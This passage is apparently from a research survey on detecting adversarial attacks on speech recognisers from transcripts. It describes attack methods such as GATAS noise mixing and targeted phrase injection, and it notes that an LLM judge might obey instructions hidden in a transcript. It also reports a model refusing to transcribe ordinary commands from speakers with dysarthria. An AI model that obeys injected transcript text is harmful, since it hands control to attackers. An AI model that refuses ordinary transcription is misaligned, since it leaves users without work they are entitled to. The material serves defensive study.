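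A SemDist value means little by itself. *Evaluating User Perception of Speech Recognition System Quality with Semantic Distance Metric* (2021) notes that the values fall in a narrow range, and tests several ways to compute them, using different language models and different ways of forming the embedding. In *SITAR*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured ordinary recognition errors on audiobook recordings. The large Whisper model had a word error rate of 2.3% and a SemDist of 0.067. The large wav2vec 2.0 model had a higher word error rate, 2.9%, but a SemDist of only 0.015. Differences in capitals and punctuation may partly explain this. Because SemDist can vary this much between recognisers, a threshold chosen for one could be useless for another.

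Both measures do worst on small changes that reverse the meaning. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient's "there is some extra bleeding" becoming "there isn't some extra bleeding". One word in five has changed, so the word error rate is 20%. Embeddings can do even worse on longer texts. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about grants gives a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating the sentence gives 0.98, so the reversal counts as the smaller change.

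Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a working program that used embeddings to check whether a rewritten instruction still meant the same as the original. It was supposed to raise an alarm when the cosine similarity between the two fell below 0.60. When "withhold the study drug" became "administer the study drug", the similarity was 0.9608. The program missed all 56 changes of meaning in the test. According to Frias, it failed because embedding similarity largely follows shared wording, and people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but replace most of the words when they rephrase it faithfully.

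Embeddings do contain some information about reversals. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared just as many words with the original, the two best of nine set-ups reached AUCs between 0.79 and 0.90. These tests were small, with ten pairs of each kind, and used written instructions instead of transcripts.

Some methods judge meaning better, but they also need the reference transcript. Ellis and colleagues had two clinicians label how much recognition errors in 298 patient utterances would change their understanding of the patient's condition. Existing measures only weakly separated harmless errors from serious ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model, agreed with the clinicians' final labels in 90% of 50 test cases after its instructions were automatically tuned, but it was given the correct conversation alongside the transcript.

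The judge doesn't have to be large, either. Lu and colleagues trained a compact language model to score how much an error matters in the situation, such as "depart at fifteen" becoming "depart at fifty". On 330 test pairs, its ranking of errors by severity matched the final human-based labels about 84% of the time. A model of that size would take little enough compute for a transcript-only detector, but it needs a reference transcript, which the detector doesn't have.

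Some attack research instead measures how close the output is to the attacker's goal. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) counts an attack as successful if the output's embedding is close enough to the target's. "Shame on you" and "you should be ashamed of yourself" could then both count as successes. This measures what the attacker achieved rather than the quality of the English, which is equally good in both sentences.

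### Natural speech with a divergent transcript

Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, introduced GATAS, a method that searches for natural-sounding speech that a recogniser gets wrong. It starts from a text-to-speech program, which represents each speech sound in a sentence by a list of 512 numbers, h. GATAS mixes each list with random noise n:

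h′ = (1 − κ)h + κn

Each speech sound has its own κ, a number between 0 and 1. The program turns the result into audio and the recogniser transcribes it. An evolutionary search, which needs only the recogniser's transcripts, varies the κ values and keeps the most promising ones.

To measure how far a transcript has diverged, GATAS removes function words such as "the" and "is", reduces the others to their dictionary forms and computes the share of the original content words that survive:

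overlap = (content words in both texts) / (content words in the original)

The search can stop early once the overlap is at most 0.5 and the audio is still close enough to the original on a standard quality scale. For example, "This is a grand season for hikes on the road" became "This is a grand Caesar for Heiks on the road". The new transcript keeps "grand" and "road" but loses "season" and "hike", so the overlap is 0.5.

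This is a rather crude comparison with the true text. Standard lists of function words include "not", so changing "do not unlock the door" to "do unlock the door" leaves the overlap at 1. Replacing "road" with "street" would lower the overlap, although the meaning is nearly the same.

Wilbrand Peña and colleagues tested GATAS on 100 sentences with the smallest version of Whisper and reported a success rate of 98%. They counted any change in the transcript as a success, even if it did not reach the overlap threshold. The average character-level difference was 0.047, or about two characters in a 40-character sentence, which suggests that many transcripts kept more than half of their content words. The average embedding distance was 0.439, compared with 0.806 to 0.908 for three other attacks. Ten listeners rated the clarity of the audio at 4.81 out of 5, and unaltered synthetic speech at 4.92.

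The examples contain quite a lot of evidence that a transcript-only detector could use. "The boy was there when the sun rose" became "The people who was there were the sunrobes", which has a grammatical error and the near-nonexistent word "sunrobes". But the test sentences were deliberately hard to predict, so their clean transcripts may also have fairly high perplexities. A larger recogniser that models language better might also make more fluent mistakes.

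### Hard cases

In the speech experiments in *Trust but Verify* (2019), the attack aimed to make DeepSpeech transcribe every recording as "he travels the fastest who travels alone", a fluent but false transcript. The table compares that sentence with four others. The "stop" example comes from the attack on Wit described earlier. The three clean transcripts are invented, and the answers in the table are judgements rather than measurements.

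| Transcript | Origin | Odd in itself? | Odd in context? | Different from what the speaker said? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is mister okonkwo's apixaban ready" | Clean, call to a pharmacy | Probably | No | No |
| "no the the other one i mean the" | Clean, hesitant speaker | Yes | Slightly | No |
| "hang on there's someone at the door" | Clean, call about taxes | No | Yes | No |
| "stop" | Attack on a sentence about masquerade parties | Too short to say | Seldom | Yes |
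| "he travels the fastest who travels alone" | Targeted attack | No | Usually | Yes |

Perplexity would do badly on this small set, since it would flag the pharmacy customer and the hesitant speaker but let the proverb through. But names don't always raise perplexity. One of Wang and colleagues' texts, which consists mostly of wrestling video game titles, had a perplexity of only 26.3, far below that of the plain sentence about Nero. GPT-2's training data probably included those titles, but is less likely to have included a customer's surname or the name of a new medicine.

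Context helps with the pharmacy call, and it would expose the proverb in most conversations. It also makes the remark about the door look suspicious, though people often say such things on the phone. A detector that tolerated more sudden changes of subject would also miss more attacks that produce an unrelated sentence. "Stop" fits almost any exchange with a voice assistant, so neither kind of check helps much with it.

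Hesitant speech is also difficult because a language model trained on edited prose assigns a low probability to repetitions such as "the the", which a recogniser may output whenever a speaker stumbles. Neither perplexity nor cosine similarity shows whether such text is more common in attacks than in clean speech, so a detector has to be trained on examples of both.

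## How a lightweight transcript classifier works and what tests have found

A developer can make training examples from ordinary recordings. A company with 10,000 recorded calls, for example, could run an attack on each one, send the original and altered versions through its speech recogniser, and label the two transcripts "clean" and "attacked". A small classifier then learns which properties of a text go with which label, much as a spam filter does.

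No published study seems to have tested whether a classifier can detect an attack from a single transcript. Researchers have tested attack detectors that compare several transcripts, and they have tested classifiers that look for other kinds of error in a single transcript. We can therefore only infer how well such a classifier would detect attacks.

### From recordings to labelled transcripts

The two versions of a recording have the same speaker and original words, which keeps the classifier from learning irrelevant differences between two collections of calls. The developer then divides the recordings into three parts, for training the classifier, setting the alarm threshold and running the final test. Both transcripts of a call have to go into the same part, because otherwise the classifier may rely on memorized wording from that call.

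If an attack leaves the transcript unchanged, the same text appears under both labels, and the classifier can learn nothing from it. This is probably common with weaker attacks, since the Semantic Gambit attack of Xie and colleagues did little or no damage to almost a quarter of the recordings. The developer can reasonably drop unchanged pairs because those attacks do no harm, but the detector's true positive rate then applies only to attacks that change the transcript.

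### Turning text into numbers

Most simple classifiers need each transcript as a list of numbers, called features. The most basic ones count n-grams, which are runs of n words or n characters. "Unlock the door" contains the word pairs "unlock the" and "the door", and its first character triples are "unl", "nlo" and "loc". Very common n-grams say little about a text, so developers usually give rare ones more weight. The standard scheme is TF-IDF, short for "term frequency times inverse document frequency":

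weight = (occurrences in this transcript) × ln(number of transcripts / number that contain the n-gram)

If "the" occurs in 12,000 of 20,000 transcripts, a single "the" gets a weight of 0.51. If "kenansville" occurs in two of them, it gets 9.21.

Word n-grams are good for recognising text that the classifier has seen before, but much worse for recognising new garble. The attacks in *Trust but Verify* all aimed at the same sentence about travelling alone, so the single word "fastest" could be enough to detect them. But a classifier has no weight for an n-gram that was missing from its training data, and a fragment such as "ographer", from Google's garbled transcript about a choreographer, may never appear again.

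Character n-grams help a little, because new non-words share pieces with those in the training data. But "ographer" is made of normal pieces of "photographer", and only its beginning is unusual.

Other features measure how odd a text is without depending on particular words. One is the fraction of words missing from a fixed word list, to which a company should add its own product and customer names. Another is perplexity, which developers usually enter as a logarithm because its values range from below 20 to many thousands. Developers can also use the cosine similarity between the transcript and the previous turn of a conversation, or between the two halves of a long transcript that has no context. A separate feature counts repeated phrases, which perplexity misses.

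The table shows two of these features for real transcripts. The first three transcripts come from Zhang and colleagues' examples for the large version of Whisper, and the last two from Abdullah and colleagues' attack on Google's recogniser. The counts assume an English word list that contains "olympics" but not "Hanuman".

| Transcript | Label | Unknown words | Words in a repeated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
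| "roaming endlessly around the park she wants to go home" | Clean | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| "roman did not listen to the wrong that hour she wanted to go home" | Attacked (AudioShield) | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| "and olympics and are on the path to a free world home", then "have fun watching people?" three times | Attacked (T-SemAttack) | 0 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| "Democrat ographer must arbitrate" | Attacked | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
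| "syempre Hanuman Temple" | Attacked | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Neither feature separates the AudioShield transcript from the clean one. Every word in the AudioShield transcript is common English, and the only visible fault is in how some words are combined, as in "to the wrong that hour". Perplexity might detect this. The share of unknown words will probably help most with recognisers that output text letter by letter, such as wav2vec 2.0, and less with Whisper, whose errors are more often real words.

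### Choosing a model

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible. A support vector machine uses the boundary that leaves the widest gap between clean and attacked transcripts, and scores a new transcript by its distance from that boundary.

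A random forest trains many decision trees on random parts of the data and averages their votes. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the perplexity is above 500 and then whether the transcript has more than eight words. The forest can therefore learn that high perplexity means little in a three-word command. Logistic regression can't learn this unless the developer adds a feature that combines length and perplexity.

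A compact BERT-type language model needs no hand-made features. It takes the words in order as input, and fine-tuning adjusts its millions of weights until it gives the right labels. Such a model could learn that "to the wrong that hour" is badly formed even if those words never appeared together in its training data. It could also memorise an attacker's favourite phrases, as a word-count model could, but this would be harder to discover.

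### A worked score

Suppose a developer has trained a logistic regression with two features and obtained the following formula. All the numbers in this example are invented.

score = −6 + 1.2 · ln(perplexity) + 5 · (share of unknown words)

estimated probability of attack = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

| Transcript | Perplexity | Share of unknown words | Score | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
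| Clean sentence | 90 | 0 | −0.60 | 0.35 |
| Garbled sentence | 3,000 | 1/3 | 5.27 | 0.995 |
| Fluent command injected by an attacker | 40 | 0 | −1.57 | 0.17 |

The classifier catches the garbled sentence. But the injected command scores below the clean sentence, so any threshold low enough to catch the command also raises a false alarm on the clean sentence. Changing the weights doesn't solve this, because treating low perplexity as suspicious would raise the command's score but lower the garbled sentence's. A random forest could flag both very high and very low perplexities, but it would then also flag ordinary fluent commands.

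Logistic regression makes it easy to see where a score comes from. The garbled sentence starts at −6, then gets 9.61 points for its perplexity and 1.67 for its unknown words. Doubling the perplexity always adds 0.83 points, which multiplies the odds of an attack by 2.3.

The estimated probabilities are accurate only for data with the same proportion of attacks as the training set. Half of the training transcripts were attacked, but the service imagined earlier receives ten attacked transcripts for every 100,000 clean ones. A probability of 0.995 corresponds to odds of about 195 to 1. Dividing these odds by 10,000 to correct for the rarity of attacks gives a probability of about 2%, so even the badly garbled sentence is much more likely to be an ordinary accident than an attack.

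For this reason, a developer should choose the threshold by scoring clean transcripts that the classifier has never seen, rather than setting it at 0.5. For a false positive rate of 1%, the developer could score 10,000 such transcripts and set the threshold so that 100 of them score above it. With only 500 transcripts, the threshold would depend on the five highest scores, and the real false positive rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2%. This step requires no attacked transcripts, but the clean ones must come from the same users and the same recogniser.

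### Why a direct test is missing

Research on attack detectors has mostly focused on audio. In their 2022 survey, Huynh and colleagues describe an attack classifier as a program that takes acoustic features or the raw waveform as input. One such classifier, trained on features of the audio's frequency spectrum, detected an attack on short spoken commands with nearly 100% accuracy. The transcript would have been almost useless for detecting that attack, because the recogniser's output was a single ordinary word whether or not anyone had tampered with the recording.

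Detectors that do use text usually need more than one transcript. The output checks in *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey from May 2026, compare the transcripts of different recognisers, or the transcript of a whole recording with those of its segments. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026) presents a "lightweight" detector that compares texts and needs no neural network training. It still needs the audio, because the texts come from running a recogniser on the same recording several times at different levels of numerical precision. A student project, *What Did You Just Say?*, reached 99.3% accuracy on DeepSpeech by transcribing each recording twice with different settings and flagging pairs that differed in more than 40% of their characters.

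These methods work because an attack tuned to one configuration of a recogniser often fails under another. They would work just as well if the attacker's phrase were perfect English, so their high scores don't show whether the phrase itself looks suspicious.

### Judging a transcript's quality from the text

Some models do judge single transcripts, but they estimate how many mistakes a transcript contains. In *NoRefER*, Yuksel, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a language model with 117 million parameters to do this. They transcribed 134 hours of YouTube speech with six sizes of Whisper and assumed that a larger version usually gives a better transcript. This gave them about 800,000 pairs of transcripts of the same speech without anyone having to transcribe it by hand.

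The model M gives each transcript a score. During training, it sees a better transcript a and a worse one b, and the probability it assigns to the right order is

probability that a is better = 1 / (1 + e^(−(M(a) − M(b))))

The model applies the logistic regression formula to the difference between two transcripts' scores to estimate the probability that one is better than the other. Training raises the probability assigned to the better transcript, and pairs whose texts differ more count for more. After training, the model can score a single transcript. *A Reference-less Quality Metric for Automatic Speech Recognition via Contrastive-Learning* (2023), an earlier paper on the method, reports that the method picked the better of two transcripts 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

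A detector has to judge transcripts of different utterances against one fixed threshold, which is harder than picking the better of two transcripts of the same speech. Yuksel and colleagues therefore trained a second version that also learned from pairs of unrelated transcripts with known word error rates. The table shows how well each score's ranking of transcripts matched their ranking by word error rate, measured by Spearman correlation (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation).

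| English test recordings | Perplexity | Trained on pairs from the same speech | Also trained on unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| LibriSpeech audiobooks | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| Meetings of non-native speakers | −0.02 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

Perplexity did badly even though it came from a model almost five times as large as the one trained on a recogniser's actual mistakes. Training on those mistakes was much more informative than training only on normal text. The same should hold for attacks, which is a good reason to train a classifier on attacked transcripts instead of relying on a perplexity threshold.

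In the audiobook tests, a model trained on pairs of clean and attacked transcripts of the same speech compared different utterances no better than perplexity did. A developer with clean and attacked versions of each recording should therefore also train the classifier to tell attacked transcripts from clean transcripts of other recordings, as ordinary logistic regression does by default.

A correlation of about 0.5 is still modest, and a detector has to predict whether the audio was attacked, not the word error rate. A mumbled sentence that the recogniser gets wrong should receive a bad quality score even though nobody attacked it, while the transcript "Unlock the door" should receive a good score even if an attack produced it.

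### Finding invented text

The closest published test concerns hallucinations, which are fluent passages that a recogniser produces with no basis in the audio. They resemble the more fluent kinds of attacked transcript, although they arise without an attacker. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) used 3,611 transcripts that the large version of Whisper produced from business calls. Human annotators had found hallucinations in 858 of them (23.8%).

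Jasiński and colleagues first tested individual features that don't require the correct text. Two of these need information about the audio, so a transcript-only detector couldn't use them.

| Feature | Needs the audio or its length? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Characters per second | Yes | 0.682 |
| Perplexity under GPT-2 | No | 0.660 |
| Fit between the text and the sound | Yes | 0.608 |
| Contains a phrase that Whisper often invents | No | 0.538 |
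| Share of function words | No | 0.509 |
| Repeated five-word phrases | No | 0.503 |

Of the features computed from the transcript alone, only perplexity was clearly better than guessing. The repetition feature failed partly because just 18 transcripts contained a looping phrase. It might do better against an attack such as T-SemAttack if that attack often causes Whisper to repeat phrases.

The list of invented phrases had an AUC of 0.776 when the program could check that a phrase was missing from the correct transcript. Without that check, the AUC fell to 0.538, presumably because people say many of those phrases on business calls. A list of attackers' commands would have the same problem on a voice assistant, since ordinary users say many of those commands too.

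They then combined features in three small classifiers and measured the results by F1, which balances precision (the share of alarms that are right) against recall (another name for the true positive rate):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it, performed best. With access to the correct transcripts, it detected 74.1% of hallucinations and had an F1 of 62.8%. Without them, its F1 dropped to 37.7%, and logistic regression detected only 15.5% of hallucinations.

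An F1 of 37.7% is not far above what a program would score by flagging every transcript. The paper's accuracy figures imply that about 15% to 18% of the test transcripts contained hallucinations, so such a program would score roughly 26% to 30%. The classifier that scored 37.7% could also use features that require the audio, and one limited to the words would probably have done a bit worse.

These findings apply better to some attacks than to others. A hallucination can be a single extra word in an otherwise correct transcript, and nearly all the cases that every main detector missed were inserted words such as "was". An untargeted attack that destroys most of a sentence leaves a classifier much more evidence. A targeted attack can leave less evidence than a hallucination, because the attacker can choose a phrase plausible enough to evade a detector, while Whisper's hallucinations aren't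 selected for that.

### Asking a large language model instead

Instead of training a classifier, a developer could ask a large language model whether each transcript makes sense. Jasiński and colleagues tested a similar approach for detecting hallucinations. With the correct transcript and a general prompt, Gemini 3.0 Flash had an F1 of 49.3%. This rose to 56.2% when the prompt listed phrases that Whisper tends to invent, and to 58.7% with ten examples from the training data. XGBoost still did slightly better. Without the correct transcripts, Gemini's F1 fell to 32.8%, barely above the score for flagging everything.

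Newer language models may detect subtler faults. That would help with transcripts like the "roman did not listen" sentence, where the evidence is in the text but takes some knowledge of English to see. It wouldn't help with a command that a customer could just as easily have spoken.

The small models also need much less computation per transcript than a large language model. NoRefER took 0.095 seconds per transcript on a desktop computer with one graphics card, so it could score 100,000 transcripts in about two hours and 40 minutes. Fine-tuning took between 27 and 59 minutes. Logistic regression on n-gram counts is faster still and runs on any ordinary processor. If perplexity is one of its features, though, the program also has to run a language model, which removes most of the speed advantage over a fine-tuned BERT-type model. Using a large language model on another company's servers also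 means sending the transcripts there.

Logistic regression gives investigators the clearest explanations, because its score is a sum that anyone can check. A random forest can show which features mattered most overall, but the reason for a single decision may be spread over hundreds of trees. A large language model can write a readable explanation, such as "the second half has nothing to do with the first", but that text may not describe what determined its answer. The language model could also follow an instruction hidden in the transcript, which a word-count model cannot do.

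A large language model may be best used as a second check on the few transcripts that a small classifier flags. It could clear some false alarms caused by names or hesitant speech, but it couldn't catch fluent commands that the small classifier had already let through.

### Detectors of edited text

A larger body of research deals with attackers who edit written text. For example, an attacker might change one word in a film review so that a program misjudges whether the review is positive or negative, while the meaning for human readers stays the same. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2026) detects such edits by hiding words and measuring how much the text's embedding changes.

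GPS first ranks the words by their influence on the attacked program's decision, using gradients computed inside that program. It then hides each of the 20 most influential words in turn. If e is the embedding of the full text and eₖ the embedding with word k hidden, the sensitivity of word k is

sₖ = 1 − cosine similarity(e, eₖ)

A small neural network with about 257,000 parameters takes the sensitivities and influence scores in word order and classifies the text as edited or unedited. In an example from Tuck and Verma, an attacker changes "The film was severely awful" to "The film was severely terrible". Hiding "awful" in the original gives a sensitivity of 0.014, and hiding "terrible" in the edited version gives 0.028. Across all their experiments, average sensitivity was also about twice as high for edited texts.

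The tests of GPS used film reviews, business reviews and news articles, with three kinds of edit and two language models. Each of the 18 combinations had 5,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, and every edited text had fooled the language model. The paper's summary gives the accuracy as over 85%, but the best version of GPS fell short of that in five combinations. Its accuracy ranged from 75.5% to 96.8% and averaged 88.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

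Results on unfamiliar attacks varied more. A detector trained on word substitutions (the TextFooler attack) did well on misspellings (DeepWordBug), with an F1 of 0.915. But when a detector trained on misspellings was tested on BERT-Attack, which substitutes words, F1 fell from 0.943 to 0.649. Flagging every text would score 0.667 on a test set with equal numbers of edited and original texts. Tuck and Verma did not test GPS against attackers who knew about it and chose their edits to evade it.

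Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022) built a related detector that watches the attacked program's output scores, called logits, when a word disappears:

reaction to word i = (score of the original decision without word i) − (highest score of any other decision without word i)

Suppose a program wrongly labels the review containing "terrible" as positive. Without that word, it gives "positive" a score of 0.1 and "negative" a score of 0.9 (invented numbers). The reaction is −0.8, which means the decision has flipped. In an unedited review, several words usually support the decision, so removing one seldom flips it. Mosca and colleagues found that reactions below zero were a sign of editing.

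The detector was trained on one combination of reviews, language model and attack, then tested on others without retraining. On average, it did 8.89 percentage points better than the method it was compared with. According to the paper, it takes a lot of computation because the program has to run again for every word. The paper leaves open whether the detector works against misspellings or an attacker who knows about it.

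Neither detector would be easy to apply to speech. Both look for text that only just fools a particular text classifier, so hiding one word may undo the effect. An attack on speech fools the recogniser, which then produces text, such as "unlock the door", that later programs may process normally. In many cases there is no text classifier to examine, for instance when the transcript goes straight into an archive.

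Text attackers, unlike speech attackers, must also keep the original meaning, so they use misspellings or near-synonyms, and the result is often slightly awkward. Ge, Hu and Zhao report a substantial difference in perplexity between original and edited texts, which fits this explanation. Carlini and Wagner's speech attacker can choose a phrase that reads perfectly well. Length is another obstacle, since GPS hides up to 20 words and most voice commands are far shorter.

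The methods might carry over better to untargeted attacks that change a word or two in a long sentence. In the Whisper transcript "blooming endlessly around the park", one word fits badly with the rest, like a clumsy synonym in an edited review. A developer could hide each word in turn, use a language model to score how well it fits, and take the worst score as a feature. But random noise caused that error, so the feature would also pick up mistakes unrelated to an attack.

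## Telling an attack from an ordinary recognition error

A classifier trained on clean and attacked transcripts may learn to spot bad transcripts instead of attacks. Suppose the clean training transcripts come from audiobooks and have a word error rate of 4%, while the attacked ones have a rate of 50%. A program that only estimates how many mistakes a text contains could separate the two groups well. NoRefER, a quality scorer built by Yuksel and colleagues, makes such estimates and was trained without any attacks. A detector that works the same way would do well in the laboratory but raise false alarms when customers phone from a noisy street.

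### Ordinary errors that look like attacks

*Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues, 2026) compared untargeted attacks with everyday disturbances, using 918 audiobook recordings. The table shows how many percentage points each disturbance added to the 4% word error rate of a recogniser built on the speech model WavLM. The columns give the energy of the disturbance relative to the speech.

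| Disturbance | Equal energy | One tenth | One hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that makes the correct text improbable | 84 | 46 | 20 |
| Another person talking | 100 | 46 | 10 |
| Many voices in the background | 72 | 11 | 1 |
| Random noise | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Another person talking, at a tenth of the speech's energy, did as much damage as the attack. The exact match may be a coincidence, since the paper prints the same noise results for a second recogniser, which looks like a copying mistake. Random noise did little harm, partly because the experiment capped its energy without raising it to the level of the other disturbances. A test that compares attacked speech only with speech in random noise is therefore too easy.

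A second voice can also add words. If the recogniser transcribes a television instead of the customer, the transcript can contain a fluent sentence unrelated to the call, as in a targeted attack. *Beyond WER* (2026), a test of software that writes up medical consultations, gives a similar example. In the quiet version of one recording, the patient mentions a dull ache in the right ankle. With noise added, the transcript goes on: "Have you noticed blood in your stool at all? I take Metformin."

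Echo and fast speech cause errors too. *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (2026) found that room echo raised Whisper's error rate by 2.3 to 15.5 percentage points, with the largest increase in the smallest version. In *PAREDA* (2026), a collection of recorded research discussions, speeding up recordings of Australian speakers by 50% raised the error rate of OpenAI's Whisper service from about 18% to 26%.

Rare words raise perplexity even when the recogniser gets them right, and ordinary errors can produce nonsense, such as "a pixie ban" for "apixaban". *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026) tested Amazon's medical recogniser on material for breast cancer team meetings. The recogniser recovered 59% of the clinical phrases, and its word error rate was 100% in three of the ten cases. A hospital's transcripts could therefore easily look worse, with no attack, than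 another company's transcripts of attacked audio.

### Text that the recogniser invents

Hallucinations are even harder to tell from attacks, because the difference is in the cause, which the transcript doesn't show. *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) defines hallucinations by their lack of connection to the speech in sound or meaning, and the output of a successful targeted attack usually fits that definition too.

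Whisper even invents text when nobody is speaking. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) compares this to an "accidental" adversarial attack. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), the large version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of the speechless recordings. In an earlier study of recorded speech, about 1% of Whisper's transcriptions contained text unsupported by the audio.

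The hallucination rate depends heavily on the recordings. Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, tested two language models that accept audio. Both hallucinated on 1.1% of English recordings from the European Parliament, but on 15.8% and 20.6% of utterances from telephone conversations. An automatic rule labelled outputs as hallucinations based on word errors and differences in meaning, so some of the telephone cases may be badly garbled transcriptions rather than invented text.

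Waldendorf and colleagues also trained logistic regressions on European Parliament recordings to detect hallucinations from the models' attention, meaning how much each part of the input influences each output word. One classifier's false positive rate, inferred from the published figures, was about 2% on new parliamentary recordings and about 70% on telephone calls. Although the classifier didn't use the text, a transcript-only detector could also produce many false positives on messier speech if a company chose its threshold using tidy speech.

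*HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) provides human annotations of hallucinations by seven recognisers on business calls. The recognisers hallucinated on between 21.4% and 43.8% of the clips, but these rates are a poor guide to everyday use because the researchers picked clips on which the recognisers disagreed. Jasiński and colleagues used the annotations for the large version of Whisper to test hallucination detectors.

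On average, ten phrases accounted for 55% of a recogniser's hallucinations, and the most common were harmless, such as "you", "okay" and "thank you". But a language model rated more than a quarter of each recogniser's hallucinations as badly distorting the meaning. Perplexity had an AUC of at most 0.62 for detecting hallucinations, so a perplexity threshold would raise relatively few false alarms over them. A classifier trained to catch fluent sentences that don't belong in the conversation would probably raise many more.

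Recognisers built on large language models make some new kinds of mistake. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) describes models that translate the speech or obey a spoken instruction instead of transcribing it. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) tested models on people with conditions that affect the muscles used for speaking. When the prompt included clinical information about the speaker, Gemma-4-12B refused to transcribe about 24% of utterances, and 52% of commands to a digital assistant, writing sentences such as "I cannot fulfill this request" instead. A detector could reasonably flag that output as suspicious, although the user had only given an ordinary command.

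### Whose speech would cause false alarms

No published study seems to have measured how often a transcript-only attack detector raises false alarms for different groups of speakers. Recognition error rates suggest which speakers would be most at risk of them. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers of English reading from *The Little Prince*.

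Newer recognisers haven't reliably closed these gaps. Metzger and colleagues found a statistically significant decline over time in only two of the eight sets. For Korean speakers talking freely in English, a recogniser Meta released in November 2025 had an error rate 15.4 points higher than one NVIDIA released four months earlier. A company that changes its recogniser should therefore measure the detector's false alarms again, even if the new recogniser is better on standard benchmarks.

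Native speakers are affected too. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) tested recognisers from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM on speakers from the US Pacific Northwest. The average error rate was 15% for Caucasian Americans, 20% for African Americans, 21% for members of the Yakama people and 23% for Mexican Americans. For Jamaican Patois, *TRIDENT* (2025) reports an error rate of 89% with the large version of Whisper, and 30% with a smaller version further trained on Patois.

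*Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) summarises research showing that recognisers are also often less accurate for children, older adults and people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cites evidence that hallucinated text is especially common in transcripts of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and more so when their recordings contain long pauses.

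An overall false positive rate can hide large differences between groups of speakers. Suppose a detector flags 0.5% of clean transcripts with few errors and 5% of those with many. If 5% of one group's transcripts have many errors, its false positive rate is about 0.7%. If the share is 30% in another group, the rate is about 1.9%. The second group would get false alarms more than twice as often, although the detector has no information about accents. The difference would be smaller with a recogniser whose mistakes mostly read as fluent text, because the detector would flag fewer of them.

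*VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a related detector, a classifier trained to detect malicious requests from audio. Its only false alarm on 647 safe clips came from a clip with a non-native accent and two people talking at once. One case proves little, but both conditions make speech recognition difficult.

### What a convincing test needs

To test whether a detector recognises attacks or just errors, researchers need unattacked transcripts with as many errors as the attacked ones. They could add other voices, crowd noise and echo at several levels to unattacked recordings, then transcribe them with the same recogniser. They would then pair each attacked transcript with an unattacked one of similar length and word error rate. A detector that only estimates the error rate would have an AUC of about 0.5 on these pairs.

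Transcripts from targeted attacks often have error rates near 100%, so the ordinary errors they are compared with should include hallucinations and sentences from the wrong speaker. The *HALAS* annotations could supply some of the hallucinations. Researchers would still need a separate sample of ordinary traffic to estimate how many false alarms a service would get, because most of the service's clean transcripts would contain few errors.

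Clean and attacked transcripts should also come from the same source. Otherwise, a classifier could learn to separate them by a difference between the sources, such as punctuation that appears in only one. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this problem with malicious Android apps. A detector called Drebin caught 96.4% of the malicious apps when they came from Chinese app stores and the harmless ones came from Google Play, but 84.6% when both kinds came from Google Play. In the first test, one of its five most useful signs of a harmless app was the address of Google's store.

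Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of ten common mistakes in every one. For example, researchers sometimes compute TF-IDF weights on the whole dataset before splitting it, which lets information about the test texts into training. This mistake would be easy to make when detecting attacks from transcripts, so researchers should set the test transcripts aside first and choose the alarm threshold without looking at them.

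#### Keeping the attacker's phrase out of the training data

No speaker, original sentence or target phrase should appear in both training and test data. Target phrases are easy to overlook. In the speech experiment of *Trust but Verify*, all ten attacks had the target phrase "he travels the fastest who travels alone", and the original sentences all came from *A Tale of Two Cities* and began with "it was the".

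A text classifier trained on seven of these pairs could score 100% on the other three by memorising one word, without learning anything that would help it flag "unlock the door".

Garbled words would not have helped distinguish attacked transcripts from clean ones in the same data. DeepSpeech made small spelling mistakes in three of the attacked transcripts, such as "fatest" for "fastest", and mistakes in four of the clean ones, including "the epoth of imfidulity" for "the epoch of incredulity". A word-list check would find unknown words in three clean transcripts and only two attacked ones.

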